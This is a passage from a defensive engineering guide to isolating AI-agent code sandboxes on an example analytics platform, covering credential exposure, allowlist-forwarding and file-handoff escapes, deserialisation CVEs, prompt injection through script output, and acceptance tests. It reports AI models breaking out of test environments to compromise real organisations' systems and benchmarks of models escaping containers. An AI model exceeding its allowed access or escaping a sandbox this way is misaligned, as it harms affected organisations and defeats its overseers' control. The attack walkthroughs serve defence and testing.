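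### The metadata service

Unit 42 found that code in the AgentCore interpreter could also obtain the role's credentials by requesting them from the micro-VM's metadata service.

AWS's newer version of this service requires a program to request a session token first. This blocks server-side request forgery, a common attack on web servers in which an outsider can make a server fetch an address but has little control over the form of the request. It doesn't block a script, which can request the token itself. Unit 42 therefore doesn't consider the older version a vulnerability in the Code Interpreter, which is meant to run arbitrary code, but does consider it one in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's main program.

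AWS has required the newer version for newly deployed agents since February 2026, but the interpreter still accepts both. Asking whether a platform uses the newer version can therefore help an assessor evaluate its web servers, but it reveals very little about its sandboxes.

A sandbox needs either a network block on the metadata address or a role with no useful permissions. The example firm should have both. Its network policy ought to block the address, but some clusters handle metadata traffic separately, so an engineer should try to reach the address from inside a sandbox.

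### Approved servers that pass data on

A firewall can enforce its allowlist correctly and still let data reach an attacker if an approved server forwards it. The security startup AIR demonstrated this against Vercel Sandbox in October 2026. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the researchers sent a specially made digital certificate from the sandbox to an approved server, the only server the sandbox contacted. Handling the certificate caused the approved server to send a request to a server the attacker controlled, which passed the information on.

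AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

Smalley's report doesn't establish how many servers handle certificates this way, so it is hard to say how widely the attack would work. Part of the difficulty may be that Vercel can't change how other companies' servers behave. A sandbox with no approved servers isn't exposed to this attack, which is a reason to keep the list empty wherever the work allows it.

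The approved server may also have flaws of its own. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, in their July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, got out of their sandbox through a service on its allowlist. GitLab concludes that if code can take over an allowlisted destination, it can reach whatever that destination can reach. Builders usually consider what data could leave through each allowlisted service. They should also consider what the service can contact and what would happen if a script gained control of it.

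Routes to internal services need the most care. Vercel (2026) announced in October that its sandboxes can join a customer's dedicated network, reach private resources on AWS and send traffic from a fixed address. This is useful to a company whose agent must query an internal database, but a hostile script would get the same route. A business partner that accepts connections based on that address would accept the script's connections too. A builder who needs such a route should connect the sandbox to one small service that handles a few kinds of query, and block the sandbox from the rest of the private network.

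### Four ways to give a script access

Suppose some of the example firm's customers keep their invoices in an online accounting service and want the agent to analyse them. The firm's vault already stores a token for each customer's account.

The firm should first ask whether the script needs access. If the customer wants last year's invoices in a chart, the orchestrator can fetch them and copy them into the sandbox as a file, so the script needs no credential. This works less well when what the script requests next depends on an earlier answer. The firm then has four choices, and the table assumes that a hostile script can send out what it copies.

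| What the firm provides | What the script can copy | What it can do during the session | What an attacker can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's token, in an environment variable | The token | Anything the token permits | The same, from any machine, until someone revokes the token |
| A 15-minute token that can only read invoices | The token | Read invoices | Read invoices until the token expires |
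| A signed link to one exported file | The link | Read that file | Read that file until the link expires |
| A credential proxy | No credential | Make any request the proxy approves | Nothing with the credential |

#### A secret in the environment

Passing secrets to the sandbox in environment variables is the easiest choice to build, because most software libraries look for them there, but every program in the sandbox can read them. Vercel calls such a secret a "transferable bearer credential" because anyone who has a copy can use it, even long after the sandbox has stopped. If the secret belongs to the firm, a dishonest customer can steal it without a network route by having the script print it with the results.

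Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) illustrates how quickly stolen credentials can be misused. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 copies of an ordinary Docker image containing decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds. They used 93% of these keys within five minutes and all of them within 15.

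These were keys on public websites, which bots search constantly, so the figures don't measure thefts from sandboxes. But an attacker who writes a script to steal a key knows where the key will arrive and doesn't need to search for it.

#### A short-lived, narrow token

Those timings suggest that a short lifetime offers little protection against an attacker who is ready. If the decoys had expired after 15 minutes, bots would still have used all the first-round AWS keys before they expired. A one-minute limit would have protected fewer than half of them.

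A short lifetime helps more against delayed misuse, because a credential that expires the same afternoon is worthless to someone who buys it weeks later. The decoy OpenAI keys received a few early requests, then none for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which consumed over 18 million tokens of text and emptied the account. The researchers speculate that thieves had held the keys until they found a buyer.

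Narrow permissions appear to have worked better in this study. Some OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used them to consume tokens. But the bots were looking for free model use and could skip keys that didn't provide it. A supplier who wants to see a particular customer's invoices could do so with a token that can only read invoices.

#### Access to one resource

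The firm can narrow access further by giving the sandbox a credential that works for only one file. Unit 42 found an example in AgentCore, where the metadata service contained a signed URL that AWS's own software uses to upload its logs. Any script in the interpreter could read and use that URL, but the URL allowed uploads to only one location. AWS regarded this as expected behaviour, and Unit 42 agreed that the restriction limited the possible damage.

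For the example firm, a signed link to one exported file of invoices would let the script read that file and nothing else in the account. This works when the file is known, but not for the customers who need several queries, because the firm would have to know in advance which invoices the script will request.

#### A credential proxy

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to an approved request. Cloudflare's version works as follows:

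1. The script sends an ordinary request to GitHub, without a password.
2. The proxy intercepts it. To read an encrypted request, the proxy presents a certificate that the sandbox trusts. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside.
3. A small program checks the destination and looks up the secret for it. The program can also use the sandbox's identity to select a different secret for each customer.
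4. The proxy adds the secret and sends the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub's response goes back to the script.

Giving each sandbox its own certificate authority limits the damage if one private key leaks, because an attacker couldn't use it to read another sandbox's traffic. The firm can also replace a secret in one place without restarting anything.

The script can use the secret without ever having it. According to @IT's summary of Docker's post, Docker Sandboxes lets a sandbox use the developer's SSH key, which proves the developer's identity to other machines, without copying the key inside. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key, but it can have requests signed with the key while it runs. The proxy's rules therefore matter as much as the location of the secret. Vercel's firewall can check a request's path, method and other details before it adds a credential. The example firm's proxy could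 use such rules to allow requests that read invoices and refuse those that create or change them.

Red Hat describes how NVIDIA's OpenShell can further restrict network access by letting one program in a sandbox contact GitHub while blocking the others. OpenShell identifies each program by a hash of its file. This works well for a coding agent whose main program shares a sandbox with the code it writes. It would do little on the example platform, where the same Python interpreter runs both harmless and hostile scripts.

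Some services have a test page that repeats the whole request in its response. If the proxy adds a secret to a request for that page, the sandboxed script can read the secret in the response, so the proxy should add secrets only for the specific paths that the product needs.

The proxy is the best of the four options for the accounting service, but it is also the most work. Someone has to write its rules, keep it running and protect it, since it can use every customer's token.

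### Anthropic's two patterns

Anthropic keeps credentials away from the code in its agent service by attaching access to a particular resource and by using a credential proxy with a vault behind it.

The first method handles Git, which most programmers use to store and share source code. When Anthropic sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the copy's record of where the original is. Code in the sandbox can then download and upload changes, and Anthropic says the agent never handles the token.

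A hostile script might be able to read the Git token, depending on where Anthropic puts it. Git stores the remote's address in a text file in the repository's folder, and it allows that address to include a token. If Anthropic puts the token there, any script that can open the file can copy it, even though the agent wouldn't normally need to handle it. If the remote instead points to a proxy that adds the token outside the sandbox, the file doesn't contain a token for a script to read.

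Anthropic's post doesn't specify which arrangement the company uses. It describes wiring the token into the remote, which suggests the first. But it also states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox where generated code runs, which is true only of an arrangement like the second. That claim may well be correct, but the post doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

A builder who copies this method can check whether their own platform exposes the token by printing the Git remote's address, reading Git's configuration files and listing the environment variables from inside a sandbox. If the token appears in any of them, untrusted code running in the sandbox can read it too.

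Even if the token is hidden, a script that can upload changes can add harmful code to the repository, and other people may later run that code. An agent that only reads source code should have a read-only token, and one that writes code should upload it to a separate branch for a person to review.

Anthropic's second method is for tools that connect through MCP. The customer's OAuth tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model calls such a tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy along with a session token. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault, then calls the outside service.

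In Anthropic's method, the orchestrator never receives the credential either. On the example platform, the orchestrator still holds a token that opens the vault for all 200 customers. If the firm adopted Anthropic's method, it could move that token to the proxy and give the orchestrator a token for each session. An attacker who took over the orchestrator could then misuse the sessions active at the time, but couldn't take everything in the vault.

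The proxy has to confirm that each session belongs to the customer whose credential it uses. Even then, a prompt injection could cause a permitted call with harmful arguments.

### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

In November 2026, Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in the credential proxy of Docker Sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes keeps API keys on the host, where the proxy adds them to outgoing requests. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, an application security company, found that the proxy could send those keys to the wrong place.

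The Docker sandbox vulnerability involved agent kits, which are configurations for coding agents published by other people. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, Docker recorded which domains could receive each key when a developer approved a kit. On later runs, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and did not compare the destination with the recorded domains. If the kit's publisher released an update with a different destination, the proxy would add the real key and send it there without asking the developer again.

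This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The proxy had the developer's authority to use the key but let someone else choose the address, just as Tymshare's compiler let a customer choose the file.

The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. An attacker could use a stolen model key to run up charges on the developer's account, or a stolen GitHub token to read private source code if the token's permissions allowed it. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test Anthropic credential. According to PCQuest, the findings don't confirm that the flaw was widely exploited.

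The log showed that Docker had allowed a connection, but not that the proxy had added a key to it. A developer who ran a third-party kit on an affected version (from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0) therefore can't rely on the log to rule out a theft, and replacing the keys is safer.

Docker's fix in version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations, separately for API keys and OAuth credentials. If an approval has no destination recorded, the proxy now fails closed by treating the approval as missing.

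Environment variables would have been no safer in this case, because a hostile kit could have read keys there without any flaw in Docker. But keeping the secret out of the sandbox is not enough, so an assessor should also ask who can change the list of destinations, whether a change requires new approval, and whether the log records each use of a credential. On the example platform, the list should be in the proxy's own configuration, where neither the model nor a customer can edit it.

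### What hostile code can still reach on the example platform

The supplier's script is running in a Kata sandbox with the customer's sales spreadsheet. The table shows what the script can reach as the firm adds controls. The first four rows are cumulative, and the last two compare ways of adding the accounting service afterwards.

| Controls in place | What the script can still reach |
|---|---|
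| Sandbox without secrets, on Kubernetes' default network | The session's files, any internet address, other pods, and the network ports of the database, the vault and the control interface; on some clusters, the metadata service |
| Outgoing connections refused, but DNS lookups allowed | The session's files, and an attacker's server through DNS; on some clusters, the metadata service |
| DNS refused as well | The session's files; on some clusters, the metadata service |
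| Metadata address blocked, and a machine role with no useful permissions | The session's files |
| Accounting service on an allowlist, with the customer's token in the environment | The session's files, everything the token permits, and any other account at that service for which the script has a password |
| Accounting service through a proxy that permits only reading | The session's files and the customer's own invoices |

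By the fourth row, the script can still read the sales figures but has no direct way to send them to the supplier. Most of the firm's sessions can use this configuration. The firm should reserve the proxy for customers who ask for the accounting feature, and give those customers' sandboxes a single egress rule that allows traffic to the proxy's numeric address, so that they still don't need DNS.

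The read-only rule prevents the script from emailing stolen data through the accounting service. Such services can usually email an invoice to any address, so without the rule the script could create an invoice with the stolen figures in its description and have the service send it to the supplier. The proxy should also discard any password the script supplies and use only the one from the vault. Otherwise the script could log in to an account belonging to the supplier and leave the data there.

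With these controls, a customer who asks the agent to compare their sales with figures from a public website will get an error, and the firm will have to decide whether to fetch such data through the orchestrator. Someone also has to think through a rule for each new service. These drawbacks are small when the 200 customers mostly want charts of their own spreadsheets.

None of the controls restricts the script's output. The launcher collects whatever the script prints or saves and passes it to the orchestrator, so a malicious script can still put anything it has read into a chart, a file or a line of text.

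## Handling files and results that come back from the sandbox

A hostile script could have chosen every byte of the results that the launcher passes to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator runs any of that data as code, the outsider again has remote code execution next to the firm's secrets, without having to escape the sandbox. The same can happen in any other program that opens the results, including one on the customer's laptop.

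### Results that run code when a program loads them

Python scripts often produce results as objects, such as a table with its own column types. To send an object to another machine, a program has to serialise it, which means turning it into bytes from which the receiver can rebuild the object. Many Python programs use pickle for this, even though loading pickled data can run code.

Hugging Face's agent framework, smolagents, had a flaw that let code escape the sandbox through the results it returned. The framework offers a local executor, which runs Python with restrictions on the agent's own machine, and remote executors, which send the code to a sandbox such as Docker or E2B. When Hugging Face announced version 1.21.0, it told users that the local executor was not fully isolated and recommended a remote one for untrusted code. But the remote executors exchanged values with the sandbox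 as pickled data, according to Aikido (2026), a security company. When an executor loaded a specially made value, that value could run code in the executor's process, outside the sandbox, so developers who followed the advice were still exposed.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2025-14931, the maximum severity score of 10. Trend's vulnerability research programme, the Zero Day Initiative, disclosed it in *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). A bug bounty programme had rejected the report as out of scope, and the vendor had closed it as a duplicate. The advisory offered no patch and recommended only restricting use of the product.

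Version 1.25.0 fixed the flaw by switching to JSON, a text format for numbers, strings, lists and named fields. The executor now raises an error if it can't convert a value safely, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*. Developers can turn pickle back on with `allow_pickle=True`, but Hugging Face warns them to do this only if they fully trust the execution environment. A sandbox for untrusted code never meets that condition, so an auditor should search for the setting. Developers may want to use it when a script returns a complex table object, but it's safer for the script to convert the table to lists of text and numbers first.

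Aikido lists only version 1.24.0 as affected and Zero Day Initiative names no versions, so a firm with an older version should upgrade too. Some builders keep using pickle but restrict which objects it can load. Red Hat warns that a determined attacker can usually bypass such restrictions.

JSON is safe only if the receiving program treats it as plain data. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a field called `lc`, and its loader turns anything with that field back into an object. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported the flaw, found that for two and a half years LangChain had not escaped ordinary data that contained the same field, so data that an attacker had influenced could come back as an object. The loader accepted only classes on an approved list, but one of those classes contacted a web address as soon as the loader created it, and an attacker could use that request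 to receive secrets from the orchestrator's environment variables.

LangChain fixed the escaping and changed several defaults. The loader no longer fills in secrets from the environment automatically, and developers can specify which classes it may create (The Hacker News, *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability*, 2025). Cyata advises treating tool output as untrusted, which includes everything a sandbox returns.

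The example firm should use a fixed schema, which lists the fields a result may contain and sets a type and maximum size for each. The firm's tables need only column names and rows of text and numbers, so the orchestrator can reject a result with any other field. The orchestrator should check the total size before parsing, because a huge file could exhaust its memory. A result that fits the schema can still contain false figures, or text cells with instructions to the model.

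### Files that a program outside the sandbox opens

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security describe seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or accepted as safe, so it did not have to break the sandbox itself. In one case, an agent altered the copy of Python in a project's folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then executed the altered copy while looking for available versions of Python.

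Pillar's researchers list five of the seven flaws as fixed. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but lowered their rating because it considered them difficult to exploit. That reason has some merit because the attacker must first get a developer to trust a project that contains hidden instructions, but developers often open strangers' projects. Pillar, which sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, gives no success rates, so its research shows that these routes existed but not how often an attack would work.

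Hosted platforms have similar handoffs. The example firm's website might make a thumbnail of each chart, and a customer might open a returned spreadsheet in Excel. A hostile file could exploit a flaw in the thumbnail software or in Excel.

Copying a file out of the sandbox can be dangerous even if nobody opens it. The Kubernetes command `kubectl cp` copies files from a container to the user's machine. It runs tar inside the container to pack the files, then unpacks the archive outside. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-11246* explains that a hostile container could supply its own version of tar and write files anywhere the user could. Kubernetes fixed this, but Launchpad's *CVE 2019-11251* describes a later flaw, in versions that already had the fix, that let links inside the archive place a file outside the chosen folder. Unit 42 argued for redesigning the command so that it runs no program inside the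 container.

In Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, the model could choose where on the host a downloaded file was saved. The framework ran Python in a cloud sandbox and used a helper function on the host to download files from it. Microsoft (2026) found that the framework's .NET version had accidentally offered this helper to the model as a tool, including the argument that set the destination. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent write a program in the sandbox and download it to a folder on the host from which Windows runs programs when the user signs in. The upload helper accepted any path on the host, so it could copy private keys into the sandbox.

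Microsoft stopped offering the download helper to the model and added a check that the destination is in a permitted folder. The fix is in version 1.71.0. For anyone who can't upgrade, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) recommends a filter that checks the path in each call to either helper.

The example firm should copy out only files that the orchestrator has named in advance, and trusted code should choose where they go. The launcher should refuse links and folders, and stop reading when a file reaches its size limit. The sandbox should not share a writable volume with any program outside it, because a script could use that volume to pass files out without going through the launcher. An image copied under these rules may still exploit a flaw in the program that displays it. The firm can reduce this risk by processing returned files in a second sandbox.

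### Configuration files in a shared workspace

A coding agent can't easily avoid sharing files, because the developer wants its changes in the project folder. Many files in that folder contain instructions for other programs, such as tasks for the code editor or hooks, which are commands that a tool runs automatically at certain moments. The agent may be allowed to write such a file but not to run its commands. If a tool outside the sandbox reads the file, it runs the commands with the developer's privileges. Cohen and colleagues found this problem with hooks in Cursor and editor tasks in Antigravity.

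NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from writing to any configuration file, even inside its own workspace, and not letting the user approve exceptions. Users who want to change such a file have to edit it themselves. This is stricter than most approval systems, but sensible because a hook can run long after anyone remembers approving it.

Identifying every file that needs protection is difficult. Claude Code's sandbox protected one settings file but left another unprotected if that file didn't exist when the sandbox started, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains. Code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks, which ran on the host when the user restarted Claude Code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as the fix. Cursor had a similar weakness because its rules protected Git's data by location, but Git lets a project keep that data in a folder with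 a different name.

A builder can instead keep all the agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. Sandlock, a sandbox for coding agents by Wang and Zheng, can capture a script's file changes, show them to the user, and save or discard them. This only protects the user if the reviewer notices one dangerous line among hundreds of harmless ones. The reviewer also can't reject every file that might run, since the developer will eventually run the program the agent was asked to write. That program should run in a sandbox too, at least until someone has reviewed it.

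The example platform doesn't need a shared workspace, because the orchestrator loads its settings from its own image and customers receive copies of individual files. If the firm later launches a coding agent, the firm could return the agent's changes as a proposal for the developer to review, and keep its own build tools from reading the agent's folder.

### Output text that contains instructions

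The model has to read some of the script's output to answer the customer, and that output can contain new instructions. A hidden spreadsheet cell can already put text into the prompt, but a script can first read the customer's files and then write instructions that mention real products and colleagues. It can also assemble the text while it runs, so a filter that checked the uploaded spreadsheet would not have found it.

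Limiting output length helps a little. Hugging Face's local executor, for example, cuts off printed text at 50,000 characters by default. This prevents a script from filling the prompt, but a prompt injection may need only one sentence. The orchestrator can also label the output as data, although the model may still follow instructions in it.

Moving the code interpreter into a sandbox doesn't stop a misled model from misusing a tool it has permission to use. Microsoft found a serious example in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. In its demonstration, an agent's hotel search tool inserted the city name from the model's tool call into a line of Python, which the host then evaluated. The developers had blocked an incomplete list of dangerous names, so a single prompt could still start a program on the agent's machine. The flaw affected agents that used one type of search store with its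 default settings. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.39.4, mainly by allowing only a few safe kinds of expression. A sandboxed code interpreter would not have helped, because the search tool ran outside it.

Microsoft therefore advises treating every tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Checking only the tool's name is not enough. Codex allowed one Git command without approval because the command's name suggested it was read-only, but Cohen and colleagues found that certain arguments gave it dangerous side effects. OpenAI has fixed this flaw too.

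Podala Narasimha describes a stronger check for an agent that manages a Kubernetes cluster. The agent may change how many copies of a program are running, but the cluster refuses a request to reduce the number to zero. Because the cluster applies the rule itself, the rule still works if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. But this check can only stop actions that the builders have defined as wrong. Reducing a busy service from 20 copies to one would satisfy the rule and could still cause an outage.

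Wang and Zheng point out that confining a single sandbox can't prevent this kind of attack when one step needs private data, untrusted content and outside communication. They propose splitting the task so that the step that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the step with network access never sees that content. This works well if the steps exchange only a few numbers, but if the second step needs a written summary from the first, the summary can carry instructions from the untrusted content.

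### A chart and a table return to the example platform

Suppose the customer again asks which products are growing fastest, and the supplier's hidden text has influenced the script. The firm has also given the model a `send_report` tool that emails results to colleagues. The script produces a real chart and a correct table, then prints a message to the model that the supplier needs a copy. The limits below are illustrative.

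1. **The orchestrator names the results.** Before the script runs, the orchestrator tells the launcher to expect `chart.png` and `table.json`. The launcher ignores every other file the script creates.
2. **The launcher copies the bytes.** It accepts only ordinary files and stops at 5 MB for the chart and 1 MB for the table. It counts the bytes itself, because a hostile script could misreport a file's size. The orchestrator saves each file under a random name in that customer's storage.
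3. **The orchestrator checks the table.** It reads the file with a plain JSON parser and accepts only two fields, `columns` and `rows`. The table may have up to 10 columns and 500 rows, and each cell must be a number or a text of up to 100 characters. If any check fails, the orchestrator rejects the whole table and returns a fixed error message that repeats none of its contents.
4. **A second sandbox redraws the chart.** This sandbox has no network access and contains only the image. It rejects anything larger than 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, since a small file can expand into an enormous picture, and saves the rest as a new PNG. The launcher applies the same limits when it copies the new file out.
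5. **The model receives the text.** The orchestrator adds the table and up to 2,000 characters of printed output to the prompt. The chart goes straight to the customer's page, because the model doesn't need it to answer the question.
6. **The orchestrator checks the next tool call.** The misled model asks `send_report` to email the table to the supplier. The orchestrator compares the address with the customer's list of employees, refuses the call and records it.
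7. **The customer's page displays the answer.** It shows the model's reply as text and doesn't load images or other content from addresses in the reply. Otherwise the model could put sales figures in an image address, and the customer's browser would send them to the supplier while trying to fetch the image. Blocking the sandbox's own network access wouldn't prevent this.

The sixth check would not stop the model from emailing payroll figures to an employee who shouldn't see them, because that employee's address is on the list. The firm could have `send_report` prepare a draft showing the recipient and the attachment, and let the customer send it. Sales staff can recognise the wrong recipient, so human approval is more useful here than for code.

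A false result is harder to catch. If the script changed the growth figures in the supplier's favour, the table would still fit the schema and the model would probably repeat the figures in its answer. For common questions, the firm could recalculate the main totals by running a fixed function, written by its own developers, on the original spreadsheet in a fresh sandbox. No such function exists for unusual questions, so the customer would have to check important figures against the spreadsheet.

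## Testing that the separation holds

The example firm has configured the separation, but the configuration files don't prove that the cluster enforces it. In 2026, three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment, and InfoQ (2026) mentions missing egress filtering. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach in July (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A script that tried to open one outside connection before each run would probably have revealed the problem.

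An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that a system must pass before its owner puts it into use. Here the firm writes scripts that behave like hostile ones and sends them through the launcher, as it would a customer's script. The model takes no part, because if the firm asked its agent to attack the sandbox, a refusal would look like a successful defence. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 escape tasks. GPT-5.2 refused four at the start, and in 92% of its failed attempts it gave up before its budget ran out.

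### Planting dummy secrets

The firm should run the test on a copy of the platform that contains no customer data. In this copy, engineers replace each of the orchestrator's four secrets with a different random string, and put more of these strings in the node's files and in a second customer's session. If a script finds one, they can tell from the string where the leak is.

Each script also needs a control run in a place where it should succeed, such as the orchestrator's own container. Otherwise, a script that fails because of a typo could make it look as if the barrier works. If the control run fails, the test is inconclusive, and the firm shouldn't count it as a pass.

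### The acceptance test

| Test | Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating runtime | Print the kernel version | It differs from the node's | The script is probably in an ordinary container |
| Planted secrets | Search environment variables, readable files and visible processes for the dummy strings | No matches | The sandbox shares an image, a volume or a user with a program that holds secrets |
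| Orchestrator | Connect to its open ports, by pod address and through localhost | No connection | The network policy isn't working, or the two share a pod |
| Cluster control interface | Look for a service-account token, then try to connect | No token and no connection | A script may be able to give the cluster commands |
| Metadata service | Request the machine's credentials | No answer | A script can use the machine's cloud role |
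| Outside world | Look up a new random name under a domain the firm owns, then connect to the firm's test server by numeric address | Neither the domain's DNS server nor the test server records anything | A script can send data out |
| Another session | Search for the second customer's string, during that session and after it ends | No matches | Customers share storage, or the pool reuses sandboxes |
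| Resource limits | Exceed the limits on memory, disk space and processor time | The platform stops or slows the script, and a neighbouring sandbox runs normally | One customer can disrupt the others |
| Sandbox service | Make the service unavailable, then request a chart | An error, and no script runs anywhere | The platform has a silent fallback |

Comparing the kernel version inside the sandbox with the node's is a quick way to notice that someone has removed the runtime setting. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products. Daytona, which used ordinary containers, reported exactly the host's kernel version, while gVisor and the three micro-VM products reported their own. A guest kernel could match the node's by coincidence, so a match needs a closer look.

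For the network tests, engineers have to check the receiving end as well as the script's output. Looking up a nonexistent name produces an error even if the query left the cluster. A "connection refused" message can come from the target machine, in which case the route is open and only that port is closed.

The last test matters because a platform can fall back silently to a weaker environment, as CrewAI's interpreter did. Engineers should break the service in several ways, since each may trigger different error handling. They can stop the launcher, set the namespace's quota to zero so that the launcher can't create sandboxes, and delete a sandbox while its script is running. Each time, they should try all four features that run code and list the processes in the orchestrator's container.

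### A sample result sheet

This invented sheet shows the example platform's first run.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating runtime | Pass | The kernel versions differ |
| Planted secrets | Pass | No matches; the control run found all four |
| Orchestrator | Pass | All attempts timed out |
| Cluster control interface | Pass | No token; the connection timed out |
| Metadata service | Pass | No answer; the control run got one |
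| Outside world | **Fail** | The firm's DNS server recorded the random name |
| Another session | Pass | No matches during or after the session |
| Resource limits | Pass | The script stopped at 1 GiB of memory; a neighbour's chart took its usual time |
| Sandbox service | Pass | All four features returned errors; no new process in the orchestrator's container |

The script in the failed test printed "name not found", so an engineer who read only its output would have recorded a pass. The test failed because someone setting up the accounting proxy had added a second network policy that allowed every sandbox to contact the cluster's DNS server.

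The firm deleted that policy and gave the accounting sandboxes the proxy's IP address. It also added a release check that rejects any rule allowing DNS from the sandbox namespace. Because a network change can affect several tests, the engineers then reran the whole sheet, and every test passed.

### What published tests have found

A firm can take many of its test scripts from *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 51 Python tests for environments that run untrusted code. Nineteen check whether code can get information about the system and its files, 17 check whether it can change files or permissions, eight check whether it can communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk.

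The researchers ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code under gVisor in separate Kubernetes pods and blocks nearly all of their network traffic. The code failed to get out in all eight communication tests, and it could write only to `/proc` and `/tmp`. But it could read environment variables that included keys and IP addresses, which prompted a review of whether the container needed them. The paper doesn't specify what the keys gave access to, so it is hard to judge how serious this was. On a research laptop, the communication tests all succeeded, and so did attempts to shut the machine down.

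For safety, SandboxEval's tests often check whether code has permission for a destructive action instead of carrying it out. The researchers also recorded "Denied" whenever a test didn't return the expected outcome, so a broken test could be recorded as a denial. None of the 51 tests checks for another session's files or for a silent fallback, so the example firm would have to write those tests itself. Rabin and colleagues cite a case in which files uploaded in one session of OpenAI's sandbox were accessible from another.

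In a newer study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared products in their default settings. They ran 28 probes on each one to look for details of the host, such as disk serial numbers. E2B and microsandbox leaked none, arrakis one, gVisor two and Daytona ten. These details help an attacker identify the machine but don't give control of it.

More seriously, Daytona's self-hosted version started its containers in privileged mode, and operators couldn't add four common protections without changing the product's source code. CrewAI directs its users to E2B or Daytona, so anyone who follows that advice with a self-hosted installation should check whether containers start in privileged mode. The study covers a single operator running untrusted code on its own servers and excludes attacks between customers, so even a good result wouldn't show that a product is safe for the example firm.

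### Release tests and outside testers

All nine tests can run automatically, so the firm should run them before every release and block the release if any test fails. It should also repeat them after upgrading the cluster, the network plug-in or Kata.

Some operators test even more often. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which describes environments for evaluating agents, tests the isolation boundary under the agent's own user account before a run and discards the run if a check fails. Anthropic now verifies isolation before every evaluation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. For the example firm, running the network tests hourly in a spare sandbox would be enough.

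An outside tester should attempt what the firm can't script in advance: escaping from Kata, misusing the launcher's functions, getting a harmful file past the result checks, and tricking the credential proxy. The people who wrote the rules tend to test the cases they had in mind. Rashidi notes that no enforcement mechanism in the papers reviewed deals with mistakes by whoever writes the policy. Rashidi adds that outsiders demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, under rules that excluded attacks needing an unsafe mode. A yearly test is reasonable, with an extra one after any major change to the barrier, launcher or proxy.

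The tester should also use a strong AI model, because attackers can use one too. Marchand and colleagues tested whether models could escape from containers, and put each container inside a virtual machine to confine any model that did. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often escaped from containers with simple misconfigurations, such as privileged mode, and succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks of medium difficulty. Neither solved any of the hardest tasks. Newer models arrived within about two months, and one, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

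Many of the original attempts cost around $1. Models also found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended, including default passwords in the surrounding virtual machine. All the tasks contained known flaws and excluded escapes from virtual machines, so the results are a stronger warning about ordinary containers than about Kata.

### Detecting an attack while it runs

Attacks can succeed without anyone noticing. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected its models' activity.

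Planted secrets can serve as alarms on the live platform. A honeytoken is a dummy credential with no legitimate use, so *PHANTOM* (2026) treats any access to one as a clear violation. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for how well this works. Suppose an attacker sees *m* real credentials and *k* dummies, can't tell them apart, and picks one at random. If the alarm misses a fraction *β* of contacts, the chance of detection is

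k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real key, four dummies and an alarm that misses 5% of contacts, the chance is 4/5 × 0.95, or 76%. The example firm's sandboxes contain no real credentials, so *m* is zero and the chance rises to 95%. It falls sharply if the attacker can recognise the dummies, so they need to look like real keys.

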